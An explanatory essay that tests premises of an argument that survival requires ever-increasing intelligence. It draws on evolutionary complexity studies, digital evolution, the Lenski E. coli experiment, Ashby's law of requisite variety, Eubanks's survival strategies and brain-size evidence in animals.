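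If two parts start out identical and each changes at random by one unit up or down per generation, the typical gap between them after n generations is √(2n), or 10 units after 50 generations and 100 units after 5,000. The gap can grow without limit unless selection or some constraint on growth keeps the parts similar, as often happens in living things.

"Complexity" here means only that the parts differ. A fence becomes more complex in this sense when its parts weather differently, but it doesn't become a better fence. In *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity*, Butterworth, Rogers and Wills (2026) therefore distinguish an organism's total structural complexity from the portion that affects its fitness, and use a model to show how the two can diverge.

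The model animal has five pairs of legs and must move, gather food and eat. Each pair has a budget of 1 to divide among the three jobs. A single good pair is enough for gathering, while moving and eating depend on the average over all five pairs. The animal's fitness equals its performance at the job it does worst. If all the pairs must be alike, the best split gives each job a third of the budget, so fitness is 1/3.

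Now a mutation allows the front pair to differ from the rest. If the front pair does the gathering, the others can specialize in moving and eating, and fitness can reach 5/11, or about 0.45, the maximum for any arrangement. But the lineage may start the other way, with the four rear pairs gathering instead of the front pair. Fitness then gets stuck at 5/14, or about 0.36, until further mutations allow more legs to differ.

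Once a lineage reaches the maximum, freeing more legs brings no benefit, but the legs can still drift apart, as McShea and Brandon's law predicts. Because the unlucky lineage needed more mutations to get there, it is more complex than the lucky one by the time they are equally fit. In this model, then, a bad start can lead to extra complexity. The model leaves out the disadvantages that complexity often has for real organisms.

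### Lineages that get simpler

Biologists have long known that parasites lose organs and genes. O'Malley, Wideman and Ruiz-Trillo argued in *Losing Complexity* (2016) that simplification is a major part of evolution generally, not only in parasites.

Microsporidia, single-celled relatives of fungi that live inside the cells of animals, evolved to become simpler. Their ancestors had working mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, but microsporidia have only shrunken remnants and take much of their energy from the host. Some have fewer than 3 million base pairs of DNA (the letters of the genetic code), about a quarter as many as baker's yeast. Biologists once placed microsporidia among the most primitive organisms with a cell nucleus because they did not realize that the group had lost features its ancestors had.

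Genes that a lineage no longer needs can disappear quickly. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has been losing DNA for millions of years. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* describes two lines of *E. coli* that lost DNA in the laboratory at 67 and 831 times the fastest rate known for *Buchnera*. Most of the loss in the faster line came from a single deletion of 35,590 base pairs, which removed 42 genes.

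A parasite arguably still needs complexity, since it relies on its host's, but *Pelagibacter ubique* has no host. It floats freely in the sea, where it is one of the most abundant organisms, and according to *Efforts to Minimise the Bacterial Genome as a Free-Living Growing System* it grows well with a genome only 20% of the size of *E. coli*'s.

Loss may even be the usual direction for genomes. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* (Wolf and Koonin, 2013) proposes that genomes grow in short bursts of innovation and then shrink for much longer periods. *Macroevolutionary dynamics of gene family gain and loss along multicellular eukaryotic lineages* (Domazet-Lošo, Široki and colleagues, 2024) reports a compatible pattern. It traces gene families from the ancestor of all cells to 352 living species, including animals, plants and fungi, and finds that in every lineage the number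 peaked at some major evolutionary transition. However, bodies and brains can become more elaborate while the number of gene families falls, so these counts are a poor guide to their complexity.

*On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* warns researchers to expect the same of minds, with lineages losing cognitive traits as well as gaining them. Greater complexity also does not reliably protect lineages from extinction. Butterworth and colleagues point out that the ammonoids evolved increasingly intricate shells and died out with the dinosaurs, while the plainer nautiloids survived.

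### Breeding computer programs

Researchers can't rerun the history of life, but they can breed computer programs that copy themselves. In a system called Avida, each program is a list of instructions, and copying errors act as mutations. The programs compete for processor time and get more of it by carrying out calculations on numbers that the system supplies.

Adami and colleagues kept 3,600 such programs on a 60-by-60 grid. Each program had 100 instructions of 28 possible kinds, and each instruction had a 1% chance of being copied wrongly. To measure complexity, they counted how many of the 28 kinds would work at each of the 100 positions. A position adds 1 to the total if only one kind works there, roughly a half if about five do, and nothing if all 28 do. The total is an estimate of how much information a program contains about its environment.

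In one run, the total rose from 49.4 to 55.0 within 203 generations, as a new ability spread through the population. Adami and colleagues argue that such a rise is bound to happen, but only if the environment stays the same and the population is large and reproduces asexually. Under those conditions, selection removes mutations that damage useful instructions and keeps mutations that add to them. They also note that simple environments produce only simple genomes, and that organisms may shed genes when the environment changes. The total also has an upper limit, since a program of 100 instructions cannot score above 100.

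Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami used Avida again in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They rewarded nine logical operations, the hardest of which was comparing two numbers digit by digit and reporting where they match. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed and the hardest multiplied it by 32. The comparison evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, they rewarded only the comparison, and it never evolved. Complex abilities can therefore evolve by ordinary mutation and selection, but in this experiment they did so only when simpler operations were also rewarded.

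The experimenters had built those steps themselves. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* reports the criticism that Avida's programs don't interact directly, so researchers have to set them tasks to keep evolution from stagnating. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that neither Avida nor Tierra, an earlier system of the same kind, produces novelty indefinitely, probably because the programs soon exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* describes a different simulation, in which organisms tended to become much more complex early on and then simpler again.

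#### What selection puts into a genome

Counting the positions where a change does harm can badly overstate what selection has achieved. Peck and Waxman (2025) show this in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* with an extreme case where the effect of every letter in a genome depends on all the others. A bacterium with 5 million letters gains only about 17 beneficial mutations before any further single change would make it worse. Every position now matters, so the count gives 10 million bits of information, even though selection has altered only about one letter in 300,000 and the rest are as random as they were at the start.

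Peck and Waxman propose to rank all possible types of organism by how well they would reproduce in a given place. If there are Ω possible types, and Q of them do at least as well as the organism in question, the information that selection has created is within 4 bits of

log₂(Ω/Q).

This is functional information with reproduction as the function. It measures how well an organism suits one place at one time, so a simple organism can have a lot of it, and an organism can lose it without changing. Adami and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, using the bacterium *Mycoplasma* as an example. Its genome holds nearly a million base pairs of information in the nasal passages and almost none anywhere else, because the bacterium can't survive elsewhere.

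#### Complex surroundings and changing ones

If selection fits organisms to their surroundings, more complex surroundings might favour more complex organisms. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, tested this in a simulation. Each organism was a formula that turned a cue, such as the temperature, into a trait, such as the thickness of a membrane. The organism's complexity was the number of adjustable values in its formula. A second formula gave the ideal response to each cue, and the environment's complexity was the number of values in that formula.

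The organisms that took over usually matched the environment. Those that were too simple couldn't respond well enough. In any single generation, the best performer usually came from the most complex group, but mostly by luck. It happened to suit the chance conditions of that generation, and a different organism did best in the next.

Rapid change had the opposite effect. When Rappeport and Nitzan kept replacing the ideal formula, the winners were simpler than the environment, because the complex groups never had time for their best members to spread. This weakens the case for treating complexity and speed of change as one pressure towards more intelligence, as premise 4 tends to. However, the simulation has no mutation or arms races, and its organisms can't detect that the ideal formula has changed, whereas an animal that notices the seasons changing can adjust.

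### Bacteria in a flask

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. They measure fitness by growing evolved bacteria in competition with the ancestor and comparing their growth rates, so a fitness of 1.5 means growing 50% faster than the ancestor.

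Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013). With fitness w and time t in generations, the curves are

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

and

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095.

The first curve levels off at about 1.70, while the second, a power law, rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The power law fitted the data better. When fitted to only the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones accurately, while the other curve's predictions were too low.

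Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then tested the curves against new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the levelling curve predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law predicted 3.9%, but the actual gain was 5.1%.

That is good evidence that the bacteria had not reached an upper limit, but weaker evidence that no limit exists. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), nearly two-thirds of the gain over 50,000 generations came in the first 5,000, and very different models of evolution can produce a slowing curve like this. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) reanalysed the original competitions and found that the power law fitted only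 slightly better, accounting for 70% of the variation against 68%. *Record dynamics of evolving metastable systems* (2020) notes that growth can look logarithmic for a very long time and still be bounded.

If the power law continued to hold, fitness would reach 10 after about 6.5 trillion generations, or 2.7 billion years at the experiment's pace. The ancestor takes roughly an hour to double, so its descendants would by then double about every six minutes, faster than any known bacterium. Physical limits may well prevent them from reaching that rate.

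Even so, these populations have been adapting for tens of thousands of generations without any sign that they got better at predicting anything. They adapted partly by losing abilities. All twelve soon lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar that their flasks don't contain, and *Using TraDIS as a complementary approach to long term evolution* (Milner, Sen and colleagues, 2026) observes that selection often favours mutations that disable a gene in experiments of this kind. One population did gain a major new ability, to feed on the citrate in the liquid, but this ability is chemical and doesn't require foresight.

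Foresight is of little use in a flask that is the same every day, and most of the world is not so constant. Even so, adaptation can continue for as long as anyone has measured it, and perhaps without limit, while intelligence stays at or near zero. Whether a lineage needs intelligence depends on which changes in its environment could destroy it, and on whether it could survive them in some less demanding way.

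## How much of its surroundings a survivor must match

Premise 2 is that a survivor must match the complexity it faces. Its best support is a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, about how many different responses a regulator needs. The theorem is sound, but that number depends only on the disturbances that need different responses, which may be a small part of what goes on around a survivor.

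### Ashby's law

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby described an organism by its essential variables, such as body temperature and blood volume, which must stay within limits for the organism to survive. Disturbances push these variables towards their limits. Natural selection favours genes that put protection between disturbances and these variables, and Ashby's examples of such protection were the tortoise's shell and the human brain.

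To find out what such protection requires, he imagined a game. Player D picks a row of the table below. Player R sees the choice, then picks a column, and wins if the row and column meet at an *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R had only α and β, D could win every time by picking row 3. No letter appears twice in the same column, so if R gives the same answer to two rows, the outcomes will differ. The number of different outcomes must therefore be at least the number of rows divided by the number of answers R has.

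The variety of a set of possibilities is the base-2 logarithm of their number, in bits, so 8 possibilities make 3 bits. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, also subtract buffering, which gives

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

Ashby's law of requisite variety relates the variation that still reaches the essential variables, V(E), to the variety of the disturbances, V(D), the variety of the responses, V(R), and the variety that buffers absorb, K.

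Suppose a farming town faces 1,024 possible combinations of weather, pests and raids, or 10 bits. Its granary and walls absorb 3 bits, so each group of eight combinations has the same effect on the people inside. The town can live with 16 different outcomes, from plenty to short rations, so it tolerates another 4 bits. That leaves 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 bits, so the town needs at least eight different responses.

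If the granary and walls absorbed 6 bits, the town would need no responses. If the people insisted on comfort and accepted only two of the outcomes, they would need 6 bits, or 64 responses. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies the law to armies, describes it as setting the minimum number of behaviours a system needs "to survive and prosper", but surviving and prospering can have very different minimums, as they do for the town.

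The law also gives no reason to have more responses than the disturbances call for. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) states that, leaving buffers aside, the least possible variation in outcomes is V(D) − V(R) or zero, whichever is larger. Here V(D) is the variety of disturbances and V(R) is the variety of responses. Once the minimum reaches zero, more responses don't help unless the disturbances become more varied.

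Having eight responses doesn't help a town that can't tell which one to use. Heylighen and Joslyn report an extension of the law by the cyberneticist Aulin:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

Here H is variety weighted by how likely each possibility is, and H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about which response to choose once the disturbance is known. If the townspeople choose among their eight responses at random, H(R|D) is 3 bits, which cancels out the 3 bits of responses and leaves them facing at least 7 bits of variation, as if they could not respond at all. If they can always narrow the choice to two, they face 5 bits, which is still one too many.

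So a survivor needs knowledge as well as responses. This doesn't establish premise 3, that matching takes intelligence, because Heylighen and Joslyn count a thermostat's wiring and an organism's genes as knowledge. A seed that sprouts only after a cold spell, for example, has the right response to winter built in and needs no reasoning to produce it.

### Protection with and without prediction

Heylighen and Joslyn use a heated room to illustrate the three basic ways to keep a disturbance from doing harm. Insulation is a buffer, but on its own it can't keep the room warmer than the average outside temperature. A thermostat uses feedback, switching on the heating after the room has started to cool. A sensor on the outside wall would allow feedforward, which means switching on the heating before the cold gets in.

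Feedforward, unlike feedback, depends on prediction, and predictions are sometimes wrong. For example, the outside sensor may start the heating just as someone inside turns on an oven. Such mistakes build up, so a system that relied on feedforward alone would eventually fail. Feedback corrects mistakes, and it works well because most deviations grow slowly enough to catch while they are small. It fails when a disturbance is sudden or very fast, which is why a person who sees a gun aimed at them should move immediately rather than wait until they are hit.

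Ashby compared the tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour and survives by watching the opponent and parrying. Intelligence helps most against disturbances like the opponent's attacks, which are too strong for the buffers and too fast for feedback. A survivor's need for intelligence therefore depends on how many such disturbances it faces, and its surroundings can become far more complex in other ways without adding any.

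### Which disturbances count

Some writers leave out the buffering term, which makes the law much stronger. Gershenson (2014) holds in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* that a system will be viable if it is more complex than its environment. His example is a factory robot that must distinguish four situations to install four types of screw, and six to install six types. He also reports that self-organising traffic lights fall furthest short of the theoretical best at the traffic densities where the lights are less complex than the traffic.

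According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, also by Heylighen and Joslyn, this stronger version "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium looking for food. It can only increase or decrease its random movement, but these two actions are usually enough to take it towards food and away from poison, although its surroundings contain many kinds of both.

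Another way to defend the law is to count the environment's conditions differently. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) defines the environment so that conditions needing the same response count as one. The bacterium's environment then has only two conditions, "getting better" and "getting worse", which the bacterium's two actions match. Gershenson similarly counts only the part of the world that affects the system.

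With this definition the law has no exceptions, but it is also much less informative. It now means that a survivor needs as many responses as there are situations requiring different ones, and we can't learn from it how many such situations there are. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology". The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences". Both may be right, since a theorem can be true by definition and still be useful to engineers. But a tautology can't show that survivors need more responses as the world becomes more complex.

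Heylighen and Joslyn come close to arguing that growing complexity and exponential technology demand ever more intelligence. They reason that a system should have as much internal variety as possible because it could face an unlimited variety of disturbances. This is sensible advice for anyone who can't tell what is coming. But one response can work against many dangers, so unlimited variety in the dangers doesn't necessarily require the same in the responses. A cellar, for example, protects people from hurricanes, hailstorms and many kinds of attack.

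Gershenson gives a reason the list might keep growing anyway. Whatever copes well with complexity tends to last and become part of other things' environment, which pushes them to become more complex too. This could happen between close rivals, but it doesn't seem to have happened to most bacteria, which have lived among increasingly complex neighbours for hundreds of millions of years.

#### Size and pattern

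Ashby's law counts disturbances without regard to their size. Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, point out that a raindrop and a falling rock may take equally long to describe, but a person can ignore the raindrop. Air molecules hit us constantly, but we need to respond only when enough of them move together as a strong wind. Someone who can make a large response may need only a rough description. People sheltering from a hurricane need to know roughly when it will arrive, but they don't need to know about each gust.

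Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam turned this into a multiscale law, under which a system must be at least as complex as its environment at every scale. The environment again includes only conditions that need different responses. In their example, an army of ants may have more than enough variety in small actions but can move a large object only by working together.

When the members of a group act together, they can do things that none could do alone, but the group has fewer distinct actions available. Suppose that each of ten ants can pull left or right. If they choose independently, they have 10 bits of variety in small actions but can't move anything that takes all ten. If they always pull together, they can move such an object either way, but the group has only 1 bit of variety. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam see the same trade-off in government. A single national education policy will suit some towns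 badly, while towns that each set their own trade policy will deal badly with a company that operates in all of them. A civilisation could therefore have many clever people and still be unable to respond at the scale of the danger. Even enough variety at every scale would not guarantee survival, because the responses might be the wrong ones.

A system doesn't have to match the randomness in its surroundings either. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, studied a theoretical device that reads a string of 0s and 1s and uses its regularities to turn heat into useful work. If each symbol is independent of the ones before it, the best device needs no memory. If the symbols alternate, 0 and 1 are equally common, so a device without memory gains nothing, but one that remembers the last symbol can exploit the pattern. This supports a modest form of premise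 2, in which a system has to match the patterns in its surroundings to get the most out of them, though it may need far less than that to survive.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published a second well-known result in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If the title were true, and if models required intelligence, premise 3 would follow from premise 2.

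Conant and Ashby proved a narrower claim about regulators that do their job perfectly and without unnecessary complication. Such a regulator always responds to the same condition in the same way, so its behaviour is a simplified copy of the system it regulates. They called this copy a model. A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good responses to a disturbance also does its job perfectly, but the coin is an unnecessary complication. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only regulators without such complications. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) adds that the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the system's state, which no animal has.

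The models can also be extremely simple. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in this sense.

Virgo and colleagues proved a more general theorem. They start with an agent, an environment and a set of good states, such as those in which the agent's temperature is safe. The agent regulates successfully if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay in good states forever. An observer can consistently describe any agent that succeeds as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on new information.

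This theorem covers agents that see only part of their environment, but the beliefs an observer can attribute to them may be trivial. For example, an agent might never change and survive because nothing around it can hurt it. An observer can credit it with the belief that the world is in some state it can endure, and nothing ever happens to change that belief. Virgo and colleagues accept such cases and use them to explain why many robots and simulated creatures do their tasks with no apparent model. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on intelligence.

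### Surviving for ever

A survivor that matches its surroundings well this year may still die next year. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asked what it would take for a species, a civilisation or the data on a hard drive to survive for ever.

A constant risk of destruction, however small, is eventually fatal. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, and a thousand years about 0.004%. To have any chance of surviving forever, the hazard rate (the chance of being destroyed in the next year given survival so far) has to fall.

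The yearly hazard also has to fall fast enough. The chance of surviving for ever is above zero only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total and no year brings certain death. If the hazard starts at 1% and halves every year, the total is 2% and the chance of lasting for ever is about 98%. If it instead falls to a half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third, a quarter of 1% in the fourth and so on, the total is infinite and the survivor is certain to die eventually. Even then, its chance of lasting a million years is about 87%, and that chance doesn't drop to 10% until about 10^100 years have passed.

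This condition applies only to surviving forever. Eubanks suggests that survival requires constant improvement when he recommends driving a little more carefully every day. But a survivor that wants a 99% chance of lasting a million years can have a constant hazard of about one in a hundred million per year, a very demanding standard that it never has to improve on.

#### One more copy a year

Eubanks found an easy way to make the hazard fall. Store some data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, always in separate places. At the end of each year, replace any that failed. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year. If q is the chance that a drive fails within a year, the chance that the data last for ever is

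(1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)…

Suppose half of the drives fail every year. The chance that at least one copy survives is 50% in the first year, 75% in the second and 87.5% in the third. Multiplying the chances for all the years gives about a 29% chance of surviving indefinitely. Most of the danger is at the start, so someone who began with ten drives would have a 99.8% chance. Adding one copy a year is enough to keep the chance of indefinite survival above zero, even though the percentage increase in copies shrinks each year.

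None of the drives is intelligent. Someone has to make the copies, but bacteria copy themselves without intelligence. So the intelligence needed to survive can stay at or near zero forever, even if each copy is very fragile.

However, the copies have to fail independently. If a comet has even a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying all of them at once, the chance that any survive ten million years is below 0.005%, however many there are. Copies also don't help if only the original counts, as with an oil painting or, for most people, oneself. A shared danger has to be removed in some other way, which may well take intelligence.

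### The survival game

Eubanks invented a game to see how complex a survivor has to be. On each turn, the environment is safe, deadly or neutral. The subject doesn't know which, and can take part, wait or destroy itself. If it takes part, it gains a year of life on a safe turn and dies on a deadly one. If it waits, nothing happens. The aim is to accumulate years without limit.

A fire always takes part, which is the simplest possible strategy. If the first three turns are safe and the fourth is deadly, it lasts three turns.

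Suppose that the even turns and the prime turns are safe, and all the rest are deadly. A subject could test whether each odd number is prime, or it could take part on every even turn and wait on every odd one. The second approach would miss safe turns such as 3, 5 and 7, but the subject would still live forever. Eubanks concludes that a subject needs to be only as complex as some survivable part of its environment, meaning a predictable series of turns in which the safe ones never run out.

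A subject that alternates between taking part and waiting only ever needs to remember one bit. A subject that finds the primes must count the turns, which takes 20 bits by turn one million and more as the game goes on. A subject can therefore survive in this environment with one bit of memory, although matching all of it would take unlimited memory. This directly contradicts premise 2, at least for this imaginary world.

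The game has no penalty for waiting, but real organisms starve if they wait too long. If the subject had to take part at least once every ten turns, the even turns would still be enough, but in a harsher world there might be no simple pattern with enough safe turns. Competitors could have the same effect by taking the easy opportunities first. So premise 2 is more plausible for survivors that can't wait long.

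#### Many copies or one intelligent system

A pattern that seems safe may have exceptions. In another of Eubanks's examples, odd turns are safe and even turns are deadly, except that odd multiples of 999 are deadly too. A subject that always takes part on odd turns does well until turn 999 and then dies.

Eubanks compares two ways to get past turn 999. In the first, which he calls "multiple independent copies", the subject makes varied copies of itself. Some will skip a few turns for no particular reason, and those that happen to skip turn 999 survive and multiply until the next disaster, at turn 2,997. Each copy can stay simple while the population comes to contain responses to many dangers. Evolution works this way, and it can go on indefinitely as long as the rules don't change too quickly.

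The second way is to be smart. A single intelligent system is gone after one death, so it has to foresee turn 999 without having lived through anything like it. It must look for a deeper rule in evidence from elsewhere. For example, studying the Moon's orbit lets someone predict an eclipse, which they couldn't do knowing only that day follows night. Eubanks writes that for the yearly chance of survival to approach certainty, such a system "has to become smarter".

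Laplace's rule of succession gives some support to Eubanks's reasoning, but only for a survivor that relies on past success alone. If all we know is that a pattern has held n times, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will fail next time. These chances fall too slowly to add up to a finite total, so by this estimate such a survivor will eventually be wrong.

But this is about how confident the system can be. If the odd turns are safe for ever, a system that takes part on all of them will survive whether or not it has good reason to expect this. A single system can also lower its hazard with buffers such as thicker walls, up to the point where no wall would help. A system therefore has to keep getting smarter for ever only if new dangers keep appearing that buffers can't absorb and simple rules can't avoid.

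Eubanks counts a civilisation as a single system, which is reasonable while all of it shares one planet. But a civilisation can make copies of its crops, its records and eventually its settlements. The more independently these copies can survive, the less the civilisation's survival depends on foresight. Eubanks considers it workable to survive either as a single system or through copies, but expects copies to be more robust. He suggests that the rarity of long-lived single systems may help to explain why we see no other civilisations in the galaxy.

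### A tax on survivors that change themselves

A single intelligent system is also a danger to itself. Eubanks imagines a robot with a "Rule Zero" against self-destruction. To cope with new conditions, the robot must be able to rewrite its own program, and some series of changes might delete Rule Zero. He argues that the robot can't rule this out by predicting everything it will do, because that would require it to be more complex than itself.

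Eubanks connects this with the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. Eubanks treats self-destruction as a kind of stopping, and concludes that no method can determine in general which self-modifying robots will destroy themselves.

Eubanks then tries to quantify the danger. He proposes multiplying the survival chances of any single intelligent system by (1 − Ω), which he calls a "complexity tax". The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined Ω as the chance that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. Each program p that stops contributes 2^(−|p|) to the total, where |p| is its length in bits. No program can compute Ω to unlimited accuracy.

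The first part of this is partly right, because no general test exists, so a survivor that changes itself in arbitrary ways can't always know that it is safe. But the robot only has to judge its own next change, not every possible program, and it can refuse any change that it can't prove to be safe. It also doesn't need to simulate its whole future. A programmer can prove, without playing through every possible game, that a chess program never makes an illegal move. Eubanks concedes that the theorems don't prevent us from predicting what a particular program will do, and he cites researchers who hoped to build tools that would work on 99.9% of programs written by people. The drawback of this caution is that the robot would reject some useful changes that are hard to check.

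The tax can't be a robot's real chance of destroying itself. Ω describes programs written at random, and robots' programs aren't written that way. Its value also depends on the programming language. Suppose we change the language so that a program runs only if it begins with ten extra 0s, and loops forever otherwise. Every old program does what it did before once the 0s are added, but Ω is now 1,024 times smaller. A different change could bring Ω as close to 1 as we like. The tax on the same robot could therefore be almost nothing or almost everything, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

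### How the requirement grows with complexity

The effect of growing complexity on the survival requirement depends on the function f, which gives the least intelligence a survivor needs to cope with a given complexity. Suppose that complexity, C, doubles every year and that both C and the requirement start at 1. The table compares three possibilities. In the first, the requirement is proportional to C; in the second, it is 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of C; and in the third, it levels off at 10, following the formula 10C/(C + 9).

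| Years | Complexity | Proportional | Logarithmic | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 10.0 |

If every new situation needs its own answer and the answers follow no pattern, the amount a survivor must learn grows in proportion to the number of situations. The survivor then has to learn a list of answers that doubles in length every year.

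The number of rules a survivor needs grows only logarithmically with the number of situations it faces if those situations are combinations of a few features that it can deal with separately. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the river is high, make just over a million combinations. If each feature calls for its own precaution, twenty rules cover all the combinations. Ashby's law also gives logarithmic growth when we measure variety in bits, because doubling the number of disturbances adds only one bit.

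The requirement levels off if new situations continue to be of kinds the survivor can already handle. The bacterium, for example, only has to notice whether conditions are getting better or worse.

The argument's conclusion holds in the first two cases, since both columns grow without bound. But exponential growth in complexity produces an exponential requirement only in the first. In the second, the requirement rises by the same amount every year, so slow but steady improvement would be enough to keep up. In the third, the conclusion is false however fast complexity grows.

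None of the theorems above determines which case applies to a real survivor. The answer may depend on the danger as well as the survivor, since a country might handle floods with a few rules but need a separate defence against each new disease. Evidence from animals can help, because brainier lineages should last longer in complicated surroundings if the requirement rises steeply.

Buffers and tolerance also change over time. If the farming town's disturbances grow by one bit a year and its people add one bit of buffering a year, they still need only eight responses. But the number they need can rise even if their surroundings stay the same. If they came to depend on a single crop, or built a weapon that could destroy the town by accident, they could tolerate fewer of the possible outcomes, and each bit of tolerance they lost would double the number of responses they need.

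## Whether intelligence is what keeps lineages alive

Premise 3 is that it takes intelligence to match complexity. If that is true of animals, lineages with bigger brains should outlast their relatives, at least where conditions vary a lot. Biologists have tested this on birds and mammals, with mixed results. A lineage lasts only if births keep up with deaths, and while a big brain often helps an individual stay alive, big-brained animals tend to breed slowly.

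### The environmental complexity thesis

Premise 3 resembles Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, that the function of a mind is to cope with complex surroundings. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth calls surroundings complex if they can be in many different states, and defines a trait's function as the effect that explains why organisms have it, usually because selection favoured it. He also stresses that the thesis makes complexity necessary for cognition but not sufficient, so complex surroundings don't always produce minds. Premise 3 needs the stronger claim that lineages in complex surroundings die out without minds.

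Godfrey-Smith set two conditions for cognition to be useful. The surroundings must vary in ways that affect the organism's well-being, and something the organism can observe must be a reliable sign of what it can't. For a jellyfish, this could mean that predators are only sometimes near, and that it can feel them coming. If they were always near, it would do best to flee all the time, and if nothing signaled their approach, its senses wouldn't help it avoid them. Growing complexity can therefore make cognition less useful if it makes the signs less reliable.

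*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) models this choice with two jellyfish. One always swims fast, which protects it but wastes energy. The other swims fast only when it senses a predator. Sensing is better if the energy it saves when no predator is near outweighs the combined harm from missed predators and burden of having the sensor.

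Suppose a predator is near on one occasion in ten, needless swimming lowers a jellyfish's fitness by 1 unit, and missing a predator lowers it by 20. Compared with always swimming, a jellyfish whose sense is right 80% of the time saves 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 units per occasion and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.40. It comes out ahead if the sensor itself lowers fitness by less than 0.32. If missing a predator lowers fitness by 50, the loss rises to 1.00, and the jellyfish would do better to ignore its senses and keep swimming.

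If it fled at fainter touches, it might miss only 3% of predators but stay calm on only 40% of safe occasions, saving 0.36 and losing 0.15. Turner and colleagues conclude that cognition can begin only if animals compensate for unreliable senses by accepting more of one kind of error to reduce the other. Good senses also use a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina, for example, uses 8% of the fly's energy.

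Godfrey-Smith never claimed that flexibility is always best. In his chapter *Adaptive plasticity* (1996), he asked when an organism does best to be "unresponsive and rigid". In *Complexity revisited* (2017), he still saw value in the thesis but regretted tying it to a general preference for explaining what is inside organisms by what is outside them. He was replying partly to Keijzer and Arnellos, who had suggested that nervous systems may have arisen to coordinate animals' own bodies.

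Seth mainly objects that Godfrey-Smith uses "cognition" both for complex behaviour and for whatever produces it. Complex behaviour can have a simple cause. The economist Herbert Simon imagined an ant crossing a beach by a path that looks intricate, although its only rule is to turn away from each clump of sand. So even an organism that needs complex behaviour to survive may get it from a simple mechanism.

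### Ways to survive without a clever brain

The jellyfish's constant swimming is one alternative to intelligence. Others are large numbers, fast reproduction, dormancy, armour and moving away. Eubanks's strategy of surviving through many varied copies combines large numbers with fast reproduction.

Dormancy can work without any forecast. Suppose each seed that sprouts in a wet year leaves four seeds, and each that sprouts in a dry year leaves none. If all the seeds sprout every year, the first dry year kills the whole lineage. If half sprout each year and the rest wait, the number of seeds grows by a factor of 2.5 in a wet year and halves in a dry one, so it grows by 25% over one of each. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. *When unreliable cues are good enough* (Donaldson-Matasci, 2013) adds that responding to a poor cue can also hedge bets, because offspring differ in how they respond.

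Fast reproduction helps lineages recover from losses. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* reports that mammals with larger litters faced a lower risk of extinction. This held for the whole sample and for large mammals, but not for small ones, nearly all of which have large litters anyway.

Birds that live year-round in cold, changeable places tend to have either large or small brains for their size, according to *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*. Grouse have small brains, and the spruce grouse survives winter on conifer needles, which are poor food but easy to find. Intelligence is therefore only one way to survive in these places.

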